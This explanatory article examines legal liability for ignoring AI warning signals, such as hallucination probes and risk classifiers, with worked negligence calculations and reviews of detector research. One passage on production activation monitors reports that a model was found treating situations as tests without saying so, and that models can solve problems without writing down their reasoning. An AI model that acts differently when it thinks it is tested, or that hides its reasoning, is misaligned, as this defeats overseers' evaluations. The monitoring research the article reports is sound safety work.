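# Liability and disclosure when AI deployers ignore internal warning signals

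## What counts as an internal warning signal, and who can be liable for ignoring one?

An internal warning signal is any output of an AI system, or of its monitoring software, that indicates a likely error or danger. The user may never see it. Courts and legal scholars have only begun to ask what the law requires of a company or professional who has such a signal but does not act on it, or who leaves an available one switched off. For now, most answers come by analogy from older law on negligence, defective products and duties to warn.

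Suppose a lawyer is using an AI research tool to draft a brief for a client who was injured on an international flight. The two-year time limit has passed, so the lawyer needs a decision holding that the airline's bankruptcy paused it. The tool writes several sound paragraphs, then cites a case that does not exist, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a volume, page number and court. A detector inside the system gives the citation a high probability of being invented. The system records that probability in a log file but shows the lawyer only the fluent text.

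The citation comes from a real brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal case. The lawyers cited six opinions that ChatGPT had made up, and they later vouched for them. The judge sanctioned the lawyers (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*). The detector is hypothetical, but the technology exists. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) for the chance that it belongs to a fabricated name, date or citation. It works while the model is still writing and adds negligible computation. One of the paper's worked examples is a legal text.

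A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is not an internal warning signal, because it is the same for every output. A score attached to a particular citation, by contrast, helps a lawyer decide what to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points to public databases of invented legal material that keeps reaching courts, and suggests that general warnings may be insufficient where checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip.

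### Error detectors and risk classifiers

An error detector estimates how likely a given output is to be wrong. Obeso and colleagues built one using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *HaluNet* (2025) describes another, which combines a model's internal activations with the probabilities the model gave to its own words and its uncertainty at each step. It produces a single risk score for the whole answer without having to generate further answers for comparison.

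A risk classifier estimates how likely a conversation is to involve danger to someone, such as violence or self-harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of OpenAI's moderation tool, which sorts content into categories and attaches a confidence score to each. In their view, a company's opponent in a lawsuit could obtain such scores and use them as evidence of what the company could foresee.

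The best-known dispute over a flagged conversation concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI flagged and banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Staff discussed calling the police and decided against it. The following February she killed eight people and then herself, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. According to Lawfare, OpenAI said the content did not meet its threshold for telling the police, which requires evidence of immediate risk.

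A lawyer can check a flagged citation in a minute by looking it up, and the person at risk is usually the client. When a classifier flags a user's threat, the deployer has no comparable way to check whether the user will carry it out. The victim may be a stranger, and acting on the flag may mean giving private conversations to the police. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that American law generally imposes no duty to prevent harm by third parties, except in particular circumstances such as a custodial relationship or where the defendant actively increased the danger. Claims over ignored risk classifiers therefore tend to face difficulty earlier than claims over ignored error detectors, at the question of whether the deployer owed a duty.

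Both kinds of signal are often wrong. Whoever runs a detector chooses a threshold, the score above which an output is flagged. A lower threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a research tool produces 1,000 citations and 100 of them do not exist. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong, is 10%. If the detector flags 80 of the 100 nonexistent citations, its recall, the share of wrong outputs it flags, is 80%. If it also flags 90 of the 900 real ones, its false positive rate, the share of correct outputs it flags, is 10%. Of the 170 flagged citations, 80 do not exist, so the detector's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, is about 47%.

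Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 citations had been bad, the same detector would have raised 107 flags, with only 8 of them correct. A defendant who ignored a flag will point to that low precision, and the claimant will reply that checking 107 citations would take an afternoon.

### Four ways of not acting

A company or professional can fail to act on a signal in four ways, which later sections refer to by these names:

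- Never installed: a suitable detector existed, and the company did not build it in or turn it on.
- Unread: the detector ran and produced its scores, but nobody looked at them.
- Overridden: someone read the flag and decided to proceed anyway.
- Suppressed: someone raised the threshold or turned off the alert, so that the flag never appeared.

The lawyer's invented citation is an example of an unread signal. Tumbler Ridge is the closest example of an override, but an imperfect one, because OpenAI acted on its flag by closing the account and declined only to call the police. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practitioners' guide, gives a hypothetical example of suppression. A company ships its product with filters and escalation prompts off by default after measuring that visible safeguards reduce engagement, and a vulnerable user then comes to serious harm. The claimants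 also allege that the company detected risk signals and did nothing about them, so the hypothetical combines suppression with one of the other failures, as real disputes probably will.

The four differ in how much the defendant knew. A defendant who overrode a flag had seen it, whereas one who never installed a detector can truthfully say there was nothing to see, and the claimant must argue that there should have been. Mukherjee and Chang compare developers that ignore their own logs with the tugboat operators in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American decision, who had no radio receivers and so missed weather warnings. In their view, the developer is arguably in a worse position because it already has the means of knowing, which the tugboat operators had failed to acquire. That seems right as a matter of blame, but no court has adopted the analogy for AI logs.

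### Who can read the signal and who owes the duty

The developer builds the model or the AI product. The deployer, such as a law firm, hospital or bank, puts it to use. The professional user is the lawyer or doctor who works with it on someone else's behalf. The chain is often longer. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses the legal statement on AI harms published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs. The taskforce describes a supply chain that runs from data providers, through the developers of general-purpose "foundation" models and the developers of particular applications, to users. Its statement is the fullest account so far of how English law would treat these parties, although it does not bind any court.

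Computing the score in the citation example requires the model's internal activations, which the company that runs the model has. A law firm that subscribes to a finished product does not have them, so the firm and its lawyers can see the score only if the vendor chooses to display it. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model can detect fabrications in text that another model wrote. A firm with technical staff could therefore partly work around the problem by running the tool's output through its own open model, though this would be difficult for a small practice.

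The duty to the client, however, falls on the lawyer. Restrepo and colleagues write that in the United States, whoever signs and submits a filing is responsible for its content, whichever tool drafted it. They find no settled product-liability doctrine that would make the vendor liable for failures of AI legal research. Hospitals in England are in a similar position. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, an NHS trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a defect in a third party's AI tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that this holds even if the trust took all reasonable steps, and that the trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. So the party that can read the warning signal is often not the one the injured person can most easily sue.

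English law may narrow that gap for makers of specialised tools. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the taskforce's analysis, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. A vendor whose detector has logged likely errors for months will struggle to deny that it knew of them. The developer of a general-purpose model faces much less legal risk because it is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee.

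A developer that runs its own service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is also the deployer, and no professional stands between it and the user. The same company reads the warning signal and deals with the person at risk, so the legal question becomes whether it owes a duty at all.

### Negligence and defective products

A claimant in negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means the defendant was legally obliged to take care towards this claimant, as a lawyer plainly is towards a client.

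Breach means falling below the standard of care, the conduct the law requires of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. One well-known test, the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm. The test for professionals is different. Choi notes that American courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession. English courts ask whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted in the same way, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. As long as hardly any lawyers use error detectors, a custom-based standard will protect those who don't.

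Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between the two is not too remote. In the citation example, the client would have to show that a visible flag would have led the lawyer to check the citation, and that the case would then have gone better. The second point is hard to show if no genuine authority supported the argument.

Damage means an actual injury of a kind that the law recognises, so carelessness that hurts nobody gives no claim. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, but Choi points out that this restriction does not apply to professional malpractice. The client's loss here is financial, so the client can sue the lawyer but may well fail against the vendor, even though the vendor held the log file.

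Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the company behaved unreasonably, as Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains. A manufacturing defect is a particular unit's departure from the intended design. A design defect is a foreseeable risk in the design that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. A warning defect is a failure to give users the instructions or cautions they needed. A research tool with its alerts off by default is open to a design claim, and one that computes a score and hides it is open to a warning claim. Manufacturing defects fit software less well, though Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect.

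Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was, whereas fault-based liability depends on a failure to take care. Under purely strict liability, it would hardly matter whether anyone had read an internal warning. In practice, the two standards have moved closer together. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability, which guides judges but is not law, has them weigh a design's risks against its utility, much as they would in a negligence case. An ignored warning is useful evidence in design cases too, because it shows that the maker could see the risk.

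All this assumes that the AI system is a product. Herbosch expects American courts to treat it as one, but concedes that a system looks more like a service if its maker hosts it and it only supplies information. The European Union has revised its product liability directive to cover AI systems explicitly. In England, according to A&O Shearman, the strict liability regime of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will generally apply only where the AI is part of a physical product, which leaves out an online research tool.

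### How little the courts have decided

Hardly any case law addresses liability for ignoring an internal warning signal. Few AI harm cases of any kind have reached the English courts, as 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) acknowledges. American courts have begun to handle what Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls the first major batch of tort suits about foundation models. *Mata* and similar sanctions cases settle that lawyers must check what they file, but the lawyers in those cases had no internal warning to ignore.

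Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, writes that courts used to dismiss suits over algorithms early, relying on free-speech protections and Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. She sees recent decisions as a turning point. One of them let a mother's suit against Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide proceed, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reported. Such a ruling means only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, the parents plead negligence and strict liability, and Anderson Kill notes that they call the lack of effective safeguards a design defect.

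The lawsuits over shootings come closest to the question. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 attack at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because it had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier. In a motion in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI denies that it owes the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist owes when a patient threatens a particular person. IT之家 reported the motion on 8 December 2026, some weeks after OpenAI filed it, and did not report a ruling.

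## How do cheap internal error detectors work, and how reliable are they?

The error detectors that need the least extra computation reuse numbers a language model already computed while writing its answer. On long answers, the best of these detectors catch about 70% of invented names, dates and citations if the deployer tolerates false alarms on 10% of the genuine ones. They can do much worse on unfamiliar material, and in one large comparison they were no better than guessing on a set of legal questions.

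### A linear probe, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers. The activations behind invented content tend to differ from those behind accurate content. A person can't see the difference by looking at the numbers, but a probe can learn to detect it.

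The simplest kind is a linear probe. Obeso and colleagues take the activation *h* for a token, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and compute

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, *b*. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the total into a score, *p*, between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the token belongs to something fabricated. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12.

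The weights come from training on examples that someone has labelled as fabricated or genuine. For each score p, the training program applies a penalty of −log(p) if the token was fabricated or −log(1 − p) if it was genuine. A confident mistake therefore receives a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this many times.

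Finally, someone sets a threshold score for flagging likely errors. Obeso and colleagues score a whole name or citation by its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. Suppose the tokens of an invented case name score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. The name scores 0.9, so it would be flagged at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.95.

Running the probe takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, while running the model takes tens of billions. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) timed more elaborate probes on a smaller model. They took between 1.6 and 6.7 milliseconds per answer, while the model took about 4.3 seconds to write the answer.

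Labelling the data is the expensive part of building a detector. Obeso and colleagues had another AI model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of long answers and label the errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the 50 labels checked. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 729 of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered items as errors. The probe's reported accuracy therefore measures how well it matches labels that are sometimes wrong.

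### Asking the model several times

An older family of detectors samples several answers to the same question and looks for disagreement. The best-known measure is semantic entropy. The system generates perhaps ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. If a research tool names the same case all ten times, H is 0. If eight answers name one case and two name another, H is about 0.5. If every answer names a different case, H reaches about 2.3, its maximum for ten answers, and the tool is probably guessing.

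Sampling requires no labelled examples or access to the model's internals, so customers can do it themselves. However, generating ten extra answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. If the model repeats the same error in every answer, the entropy is 0 and the method doesn't detect the error.

### The favourable results

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many errors a detector catches at the threshold a deployer chose.

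Obeso and colleagues tested probes on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the largest model, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 for long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A LoRA probe, which also trains small additions to the model's own layers, reached 0.90. These additions can change what the model writes, but a training penalty kept the changes small.

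The recall figures are more useful for a dispute over an ignored flag. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model with the false positive rate fixed at 10%:

| Test material | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 40% | 69% | 65% |

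The probes were not trained on the medical questions or the mathematics problems, so those results are encouraging. But even the LoRA probe missed more than a quarter of the fabrications in long text. The earlier citation example assumed a detector with 80% recall at the same false positive rate, which is better than any of these probes achieved on long answers.

The researchers also tried stopping the model and having it decline to answer whenever a score crossed the threshold. Cutting fabrications meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the probes were not yet reliable enough for production use. A vendor that left such a detector out in 2025 could cite that conclusion. But it concerned a system that blocked answers automatically, and showing a lawyer a warning has a much smaller downside than withholding the answer.

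In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on long answers from open models with up to 405 billion parameters. (A "hallucination" is fluent output that is false or unsupported.) The probe needed only one answer from the model, but it performed comparably to methods that need many and used up to 100 times less computation.

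Some detectors can give a warning before the model has written anything. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to read the model's activations for the user's question and predict whether its answer would be correct. On trivia questions put to Qwen-2.5-7B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.87 from the question alone and 0.94 from the question and answer together, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. The researchers suggest sending risky questions to a stronger model or a slower checking process, which would give a deployer an option besides showing the flag to the user.

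Running the detector reportedly takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate a single token. That looks slightly low for the larger detectors, which have up to 37 million parameters; a rough count gives about 0.5% on a 7-billion-parameter model. Either amount is trivial compared with the computation needed for an answer hundreds of tokens long.

The names HALT and DRIFT have each been used for two different detectors. Bhatnagar and colleagues posted their paper on 20 January 2026 as *HALT* and renamed it DRIFT ten days later. Their detector reads a single layer of the model. A different paper, *HALT* (2026), describes a detector that reads only the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The other DRIFT, which compares activations at several layers, appeared in May 2026 in the study that casts most doubt on the field's progress.

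### The case that much of the progress is illusory

That study, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), compared 22 detection methods on six collections of test questions, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller selection on 11 other models. In four of the six collections, the text given to the model already contained both a correct and a false answer, so a detector could score well by picking up differences in wording without detecting the model's own errors.

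A control that compares only the words in the answers, with no access to the model, scored an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used collection of general questions. The paper's own DRIFT probe scored 0.96 on the same collection, but its score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead.

The other two collections use answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, most established methods did little better than chance. The main exceptions were supervised probes (trained on labelled examples) that read the model's upper layers. DRIFT and SAPLMA (a simple probe from 2023) both scored about 0.91 on the main model and averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. The word-matching control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may explain part of the probes' performance.

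RAGTruth, the other collection, is closer to how a legal research tool works, since the system answers from documents it has retrieved. The two leading probes scored 0.47 and 0.46 there, slightly worse than guessing. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results, a probe that compares activations across ten generated answers scored 0.78, although they write that every method fell between 0.43 and 0.57. That probe deserves a follow-up, but it would require most of the computation that sampling does.

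On a set of 499 questions about legal cases, DRIFT scored 0.53 and SAPLMA 0.48. This was one of the sets whose prompts already contained the answers, so it does not reproduce how a lawyer would use a research tool. But a vendor who advertised a probe's general accuracy to law firms would have to explain why these two failed on legal questions.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ask whether complicated probes are worth building. They showed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters true and false ready-made answers and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation for one group from the average for the other to get a single direction running from "true" to "false". Measuring only how far each activation lay along that direction detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.83. When they removed the direction from the activations, detection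 fell to chance.

An ordinary linear probe with a penalty on large weights scored 0.95, and none of 12 more complicated designs did better. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, across 12 combinations of model and test set, a small neural network's score never differed from a linear probe's by more than 0.01.

But the 0.95 score comes from models reading answers that someone else had written, so it doesn't estimate performance in use. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot on 817 answers, about 45% of them wrong. The probe scored 0.94 on ready-made answers, but the direction it learned from them scored 0.48 on text the model had generated. This shows that a probe trained on the wrong kind of text can be useless. Detection in generated text may still be possible, since the researchers did not train a new probe on the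 generated answers.

Obeso and colleagues and Bhatnagar and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on answers that models had written themselves. Han and colleagues also tested on generated text, so the flaw of placing answers in the prompt does not undermine any of these results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not include these detectors in their comparison. Together, the studies suggest that a supervised probe can work well on text like the text it was trained on, but that a high score on a popular benchmark is weak evidence that it will work anywhere else.

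### New subjects and confident errors

The more new material differs from a detector's training data, the more the detector's accuracy falls. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained their detector on one set of questions and tested it on others. When it could read the answers, its AUROC mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.93, but all four sets consisted of short questions with definite answers. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu moved a probe from HaluBench to other material, it scored 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.48 on the legal questions. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones.

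Lee and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The direction that separates true from false in one of their datasets was almost at right angles to the direction in another, so weights learned on one would be of little use on the other. They expect a modest number of labelled examples from the new subject to be enough to retrain a probe. For a law firm or hospital, that would mean paying its own staff to check a sample of outputs, even if the computation is nearly free.

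Some errors are also harder to detect than others. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes to find invented items, but many errors are false statements about real ones. The probes target errors like *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that does not exist. If a tool cites a real decision for a proposition that the court rejected, there is no invented name to flag. The probes' results on mathematics suggest that they detect some wider sign of error, but a citation without a flag may still not support the argument.

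Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their detector can catch errors caused by the model's lack of relevant knowledge, but not errors it learned from false training data or mistakes in reasoning. A widely repeated misreading of a statute could therefore get a low risk score.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, distinguish "confused" errors, which leave signs of instability in the model's activations, from "stubborn" ones, in which the layers settle early on a wrong answer. They say existing methods that read a model's internals fail to detect stubborn errors. Their detector, GHOST, mainly targets confused errors and treats early settling as an additional clue. They report that it beat comparable methods on four test sets and used over 90% less computation than methods that work from outside the model. One of the four was RAGTruth, so the poor results on that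 test set may not be final.

### What a customer can do without the activations

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can attach a probe to it directly. A customer that receives only a vendor's text has to run that text through an open model of its own, and Han and colleagues found that a smaller model could be used for this. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes on a separate model typically had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than probes on the model that wrote the text. The separate model has to process the whole text, which takes extra computation. Every probe also did worse on text from larger models, probably because a small model lacks some of the knowledge needed to recognise a correct answer. The largest model in those tests had 70 billion parameters, so the gap would probably be wider for a firm buying a leading commercial product.

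If the interface also returns the probability of each word, the deployer can use a detector such as *HALT*, which looks for patterns in those probabilities over the course of the answer. The model has already computed the probabilities, so the detector needs little extra computation. Simply averaging the probabilities works poorly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found almost no difference in average probability between false and accurate answers, because models often assign high probability to the wrong words.

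The remaining option is sampling, which works with any product that will answer the same question repeatedly. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, a method that checks ten sampled answers for contradictions scored only 0.54 on both HaluBench and RAGTruth. A customer without access to activations therefore has worse and usually more expensive detectors to choose from than the vendor does.

### Monitors in production

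Lindsey (2026) writes in a December post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's activations into text. He adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two models together, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, and the researchers used other methods to check their findings. In a pre-release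 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output.

Anthropic wants these tools to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, which is a different job from detecting invented citations. Lindsey notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. A tool that generates a written description also needs much more computation than a linear probe. The production monitors show that a large developer can read activations while customers are using its models, which makes it harder for such a developer to argue that internal monitoring is impractical. They do not measure how often a probe would catch a wrong drug dose or a fictitious case.

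The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

### What a court would need to know about a particular detector

To assess a warning that a firm ignored, and to decide whether a reasonable deployer would have acted on it, a court would need the detector's recall and false positive rate on the kind of work the deployer was doing, with the model and threshold in use at the time. A vendor's AUROC on a public benchmark would be of little help.

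Obeso and colleagues calculate their false positive rate per name, date or citation, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a document can be much higher. Suppose a legal memo contains 20 genuine citations and the detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A detector that highlights individual citations might still be quite useful with a 10% error rate. But if it instead put a single warning at the top of the memo whenever it flagged a citation, most memos like this one would carry the warning, and lawyers would soon stop reading it.

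The court would also need to know whether the scores are calibrated. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are wrong. A good AUROC does not guarantee calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score from a calibrated detector would leave the AUROC unchanged, but about 80% of the outputs that score 0.4 would then be wrong.

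Calibration can also fail when a detector moves from the laboratory to an office. Suppose a vendor calibrates a detector on citations of which half are false. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that the citation is false. In the firm's own work, only 10% of citations are false, so the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. If the detector responds to true and false citations as before, the correct odds for that score are 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. On these assumptions, a claimant who read "0.8" in the log as an 80% chance of fabrication would be wrong, although a 31% chance is still a good reason to look up the citation.

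A deployer can measure a detector's reliability by checking a random sample of outputs, including ones the detector did not flag. If staff check only the flagged outputs, they will learn the detector's precision but not how many errors it misses. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10% of citations are false, checking 1,000 should turn up about 100 false ones. If the detector had flagged 70 of those, its estimated recall would be 70%, give or take about 9 percentage points. Checking only 100 citations would turn up about ten false ones, and the margin would grow to nearly 30 points.

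## When is it negligent to ignore a flag or leave a detector unused?

Ignoring a flag is most likely to be negligent when checking it would have cost much less than the harm the check could be expected to prevent. Leaving a detector unused is harder to prove negligent, because the defendant can often reply that hardly anyone else used one. Most of the reasoning on both points comes from two American decisions about lost barges. For doctors, lawyers and other professionals, their profession's usual practice often matters more than either decision.

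### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The weather was fair, but a gale rose the next day and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast two forecasts on the 8th, the second worse than the first. Neither tug's master heard them, because the radios did not work. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

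The company's best defence was that most of its competitors did not provide radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected it. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device and that courts ultimately decide what care is required. A suitable radio cost little, was "reasonably reliable if kept up", and warned of dangers that a crew could not learn of any other way.

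Lawyers often cite the case for the idea that following custom is no defence. Strictly, the court held that the tugs were unseaworthy, which is a maritime rule, but the reasoning has been applied well beyond shipping. The court had no settled custom to overrule, because one towing line had equipped its tugs with the device and the others had left the matter to their crews. Where some companies had thought the device necessary, Hand wrote, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The decision is therefore strong authority against a firm that lags behind its competitors, but weaker against one that does what everybody does.

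Auditing may be approaching that sort of split. *AI* (Jones and Highley, 2026), an article from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, describes a growing divide between the six largest audit firms and the rest of the market. The large firms have invested heavily in AI that, among other things, looks for patterns suggesting fraud or error. A smaller firm that missed a fraud might have to explain why it had nothing similar. It could answer that an AI audit system, unlike a tug's radio, may not be cheap for a small practice.

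### Is a firm with flags worse placed than the tug owner?

Mukherjee and Chang consider a company that ignores its own logs worse than the tug owner. They rely partly on the American Law Institute's 2010 restatement of tort law, under which courts take account of any skill or knowledge a defendant has beyond what most people have. They also cite product liability cases in which a manufacturer's internal risk assessments helped to prove what it could foresee. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's cost-benefit analyses were evidence that it knew about fuel-system risks. Mukherjee and Chang regard a logged risk score as the digital equivalent of such a document, and conclude that having the logs creates a duty to act on them.

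The point about foreseeability is persuasive, but the conclusion goes too far, because foreseeing a risk is only part of negligence. A reasonable company can know about a small risk and decide that removing it would cost too much.

The comparison with the tugs is also less exact than it seems, because the tugs had radios on board and the owner's fault was taking no responsibility for them. That resembles a firm whose staff installed a detector on their own initiative and let it stop working.

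The quality of the warning matters more. Forecasts came twice a day and drew on information from a wide area, but the evening forecast understated the storm. It predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong", and the tugs met a gale of 40 to 50 miles an hour. Hand asked what prudent masters would have done with the warning, and did not require it to be exact. He had unusually good evidence, because four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast, which was milder than the evening one.

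Nobody has comparable evidence of what careful lawyers do when a detector flags a citation and most of its flags are false alarms. Mukherjee and Chang's argument therefore works only for a signal that a sensible person would act on. A company does not become negligent by logging a signal so unreliable that sensible people would ignore it.

### The Hand formula, with numbers

Fifteen years later, the same judge offered a way to tell these situations apart. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York and drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. But its attendant, the "bargee", had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

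Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of harm (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand offered this formula tentatively, to make the idea clearer, and English courts weigh similar factors without it. Courts seldom have figures to put into the formula, but an error detector can supply some of them if someone has measured how often it is right.

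Suppose a law firm's research tool produces 10,000 citations, of which 200 (2%) are invented. The detector flags 160 of the invented citations (80% recall) and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones (a 5% false positive rate), for a total of 650 flags. Checking a citation costs $10 and always reveals whether it is genuine. An invented citation that nobody catches costs $500, whether the firm or the client bears the loss.

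| What the firm checks | Number of checks | Cost | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every citation | 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the flagged citations | 650 | $6,500 | $80,000 |
| Only the unflagged citations | 9,350 | $93,500 | $20,000 |

Under the formula, a firm without a detector would not be negligent for failing to check everything, because doing so only breaks even. A firm that ignored the 650 flags would have a much harder time defending itself, since it would have saved $6,500 at an expected cost of $80,000.

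The same comparison can be made for a single citation, which costs $10 to check. About 25% of the flags are correct (160 out of 650), so the expected loss from ignoring one is about $123. Only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged citations are invented, so the expected loss from leaving one unchecked is about $2. Before the detector ran, the expected loss was $10 for every citation, the same as the cost of checking it.

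A good detector strengthens the case for checking what it flags but weakens the case for checking the rest, which helps defendants. If the firm checks all 650 flags and one of the 40 unflagged fabrications slips through, it can argue that it checked what reasonable care required. That argument fails where a rule requires every item to be checked, as it does when lawyers file citations in court. Restrepo and colleagues add a practical reason for such a rule. A tool can produce a long run of sound text before it invents a case, so a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may relax just when more care is needed.

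Ignoring a flag can also be reasonable. If only 0.01% of the citations were invented, that would be one in the 10,000, and the detector would still raise about 500 false alarms. Ignoring each flag would then lose about $0.80 on average, so spending $10 to check it would be wasteful. With this detector and these costs, checking flags is worthwhile only if more than about one citation in 800 is invented.

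The assumed detector is rather good. Obeso and colleagues' best probe had 72% recall and a 10% false positive rate on long answers. At those rates, about 13% of flags would be correct and each flagged citation would have an expected loss of about $64, which still justifies a check. If a detector did no better than chance on legal material, the expected loss would be $10 for every citation, flagged or not, and its flags would add nothing to a claimant's case.

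Low precision is a poor defence when the possible injury is severe. A flag is worth checking if the chance that it is correct exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss it could prevent. That threshold is 2% for a $10 check and a $500 loss, and 0.02% for a $100 scan review that might prevent a $500,000 injury.

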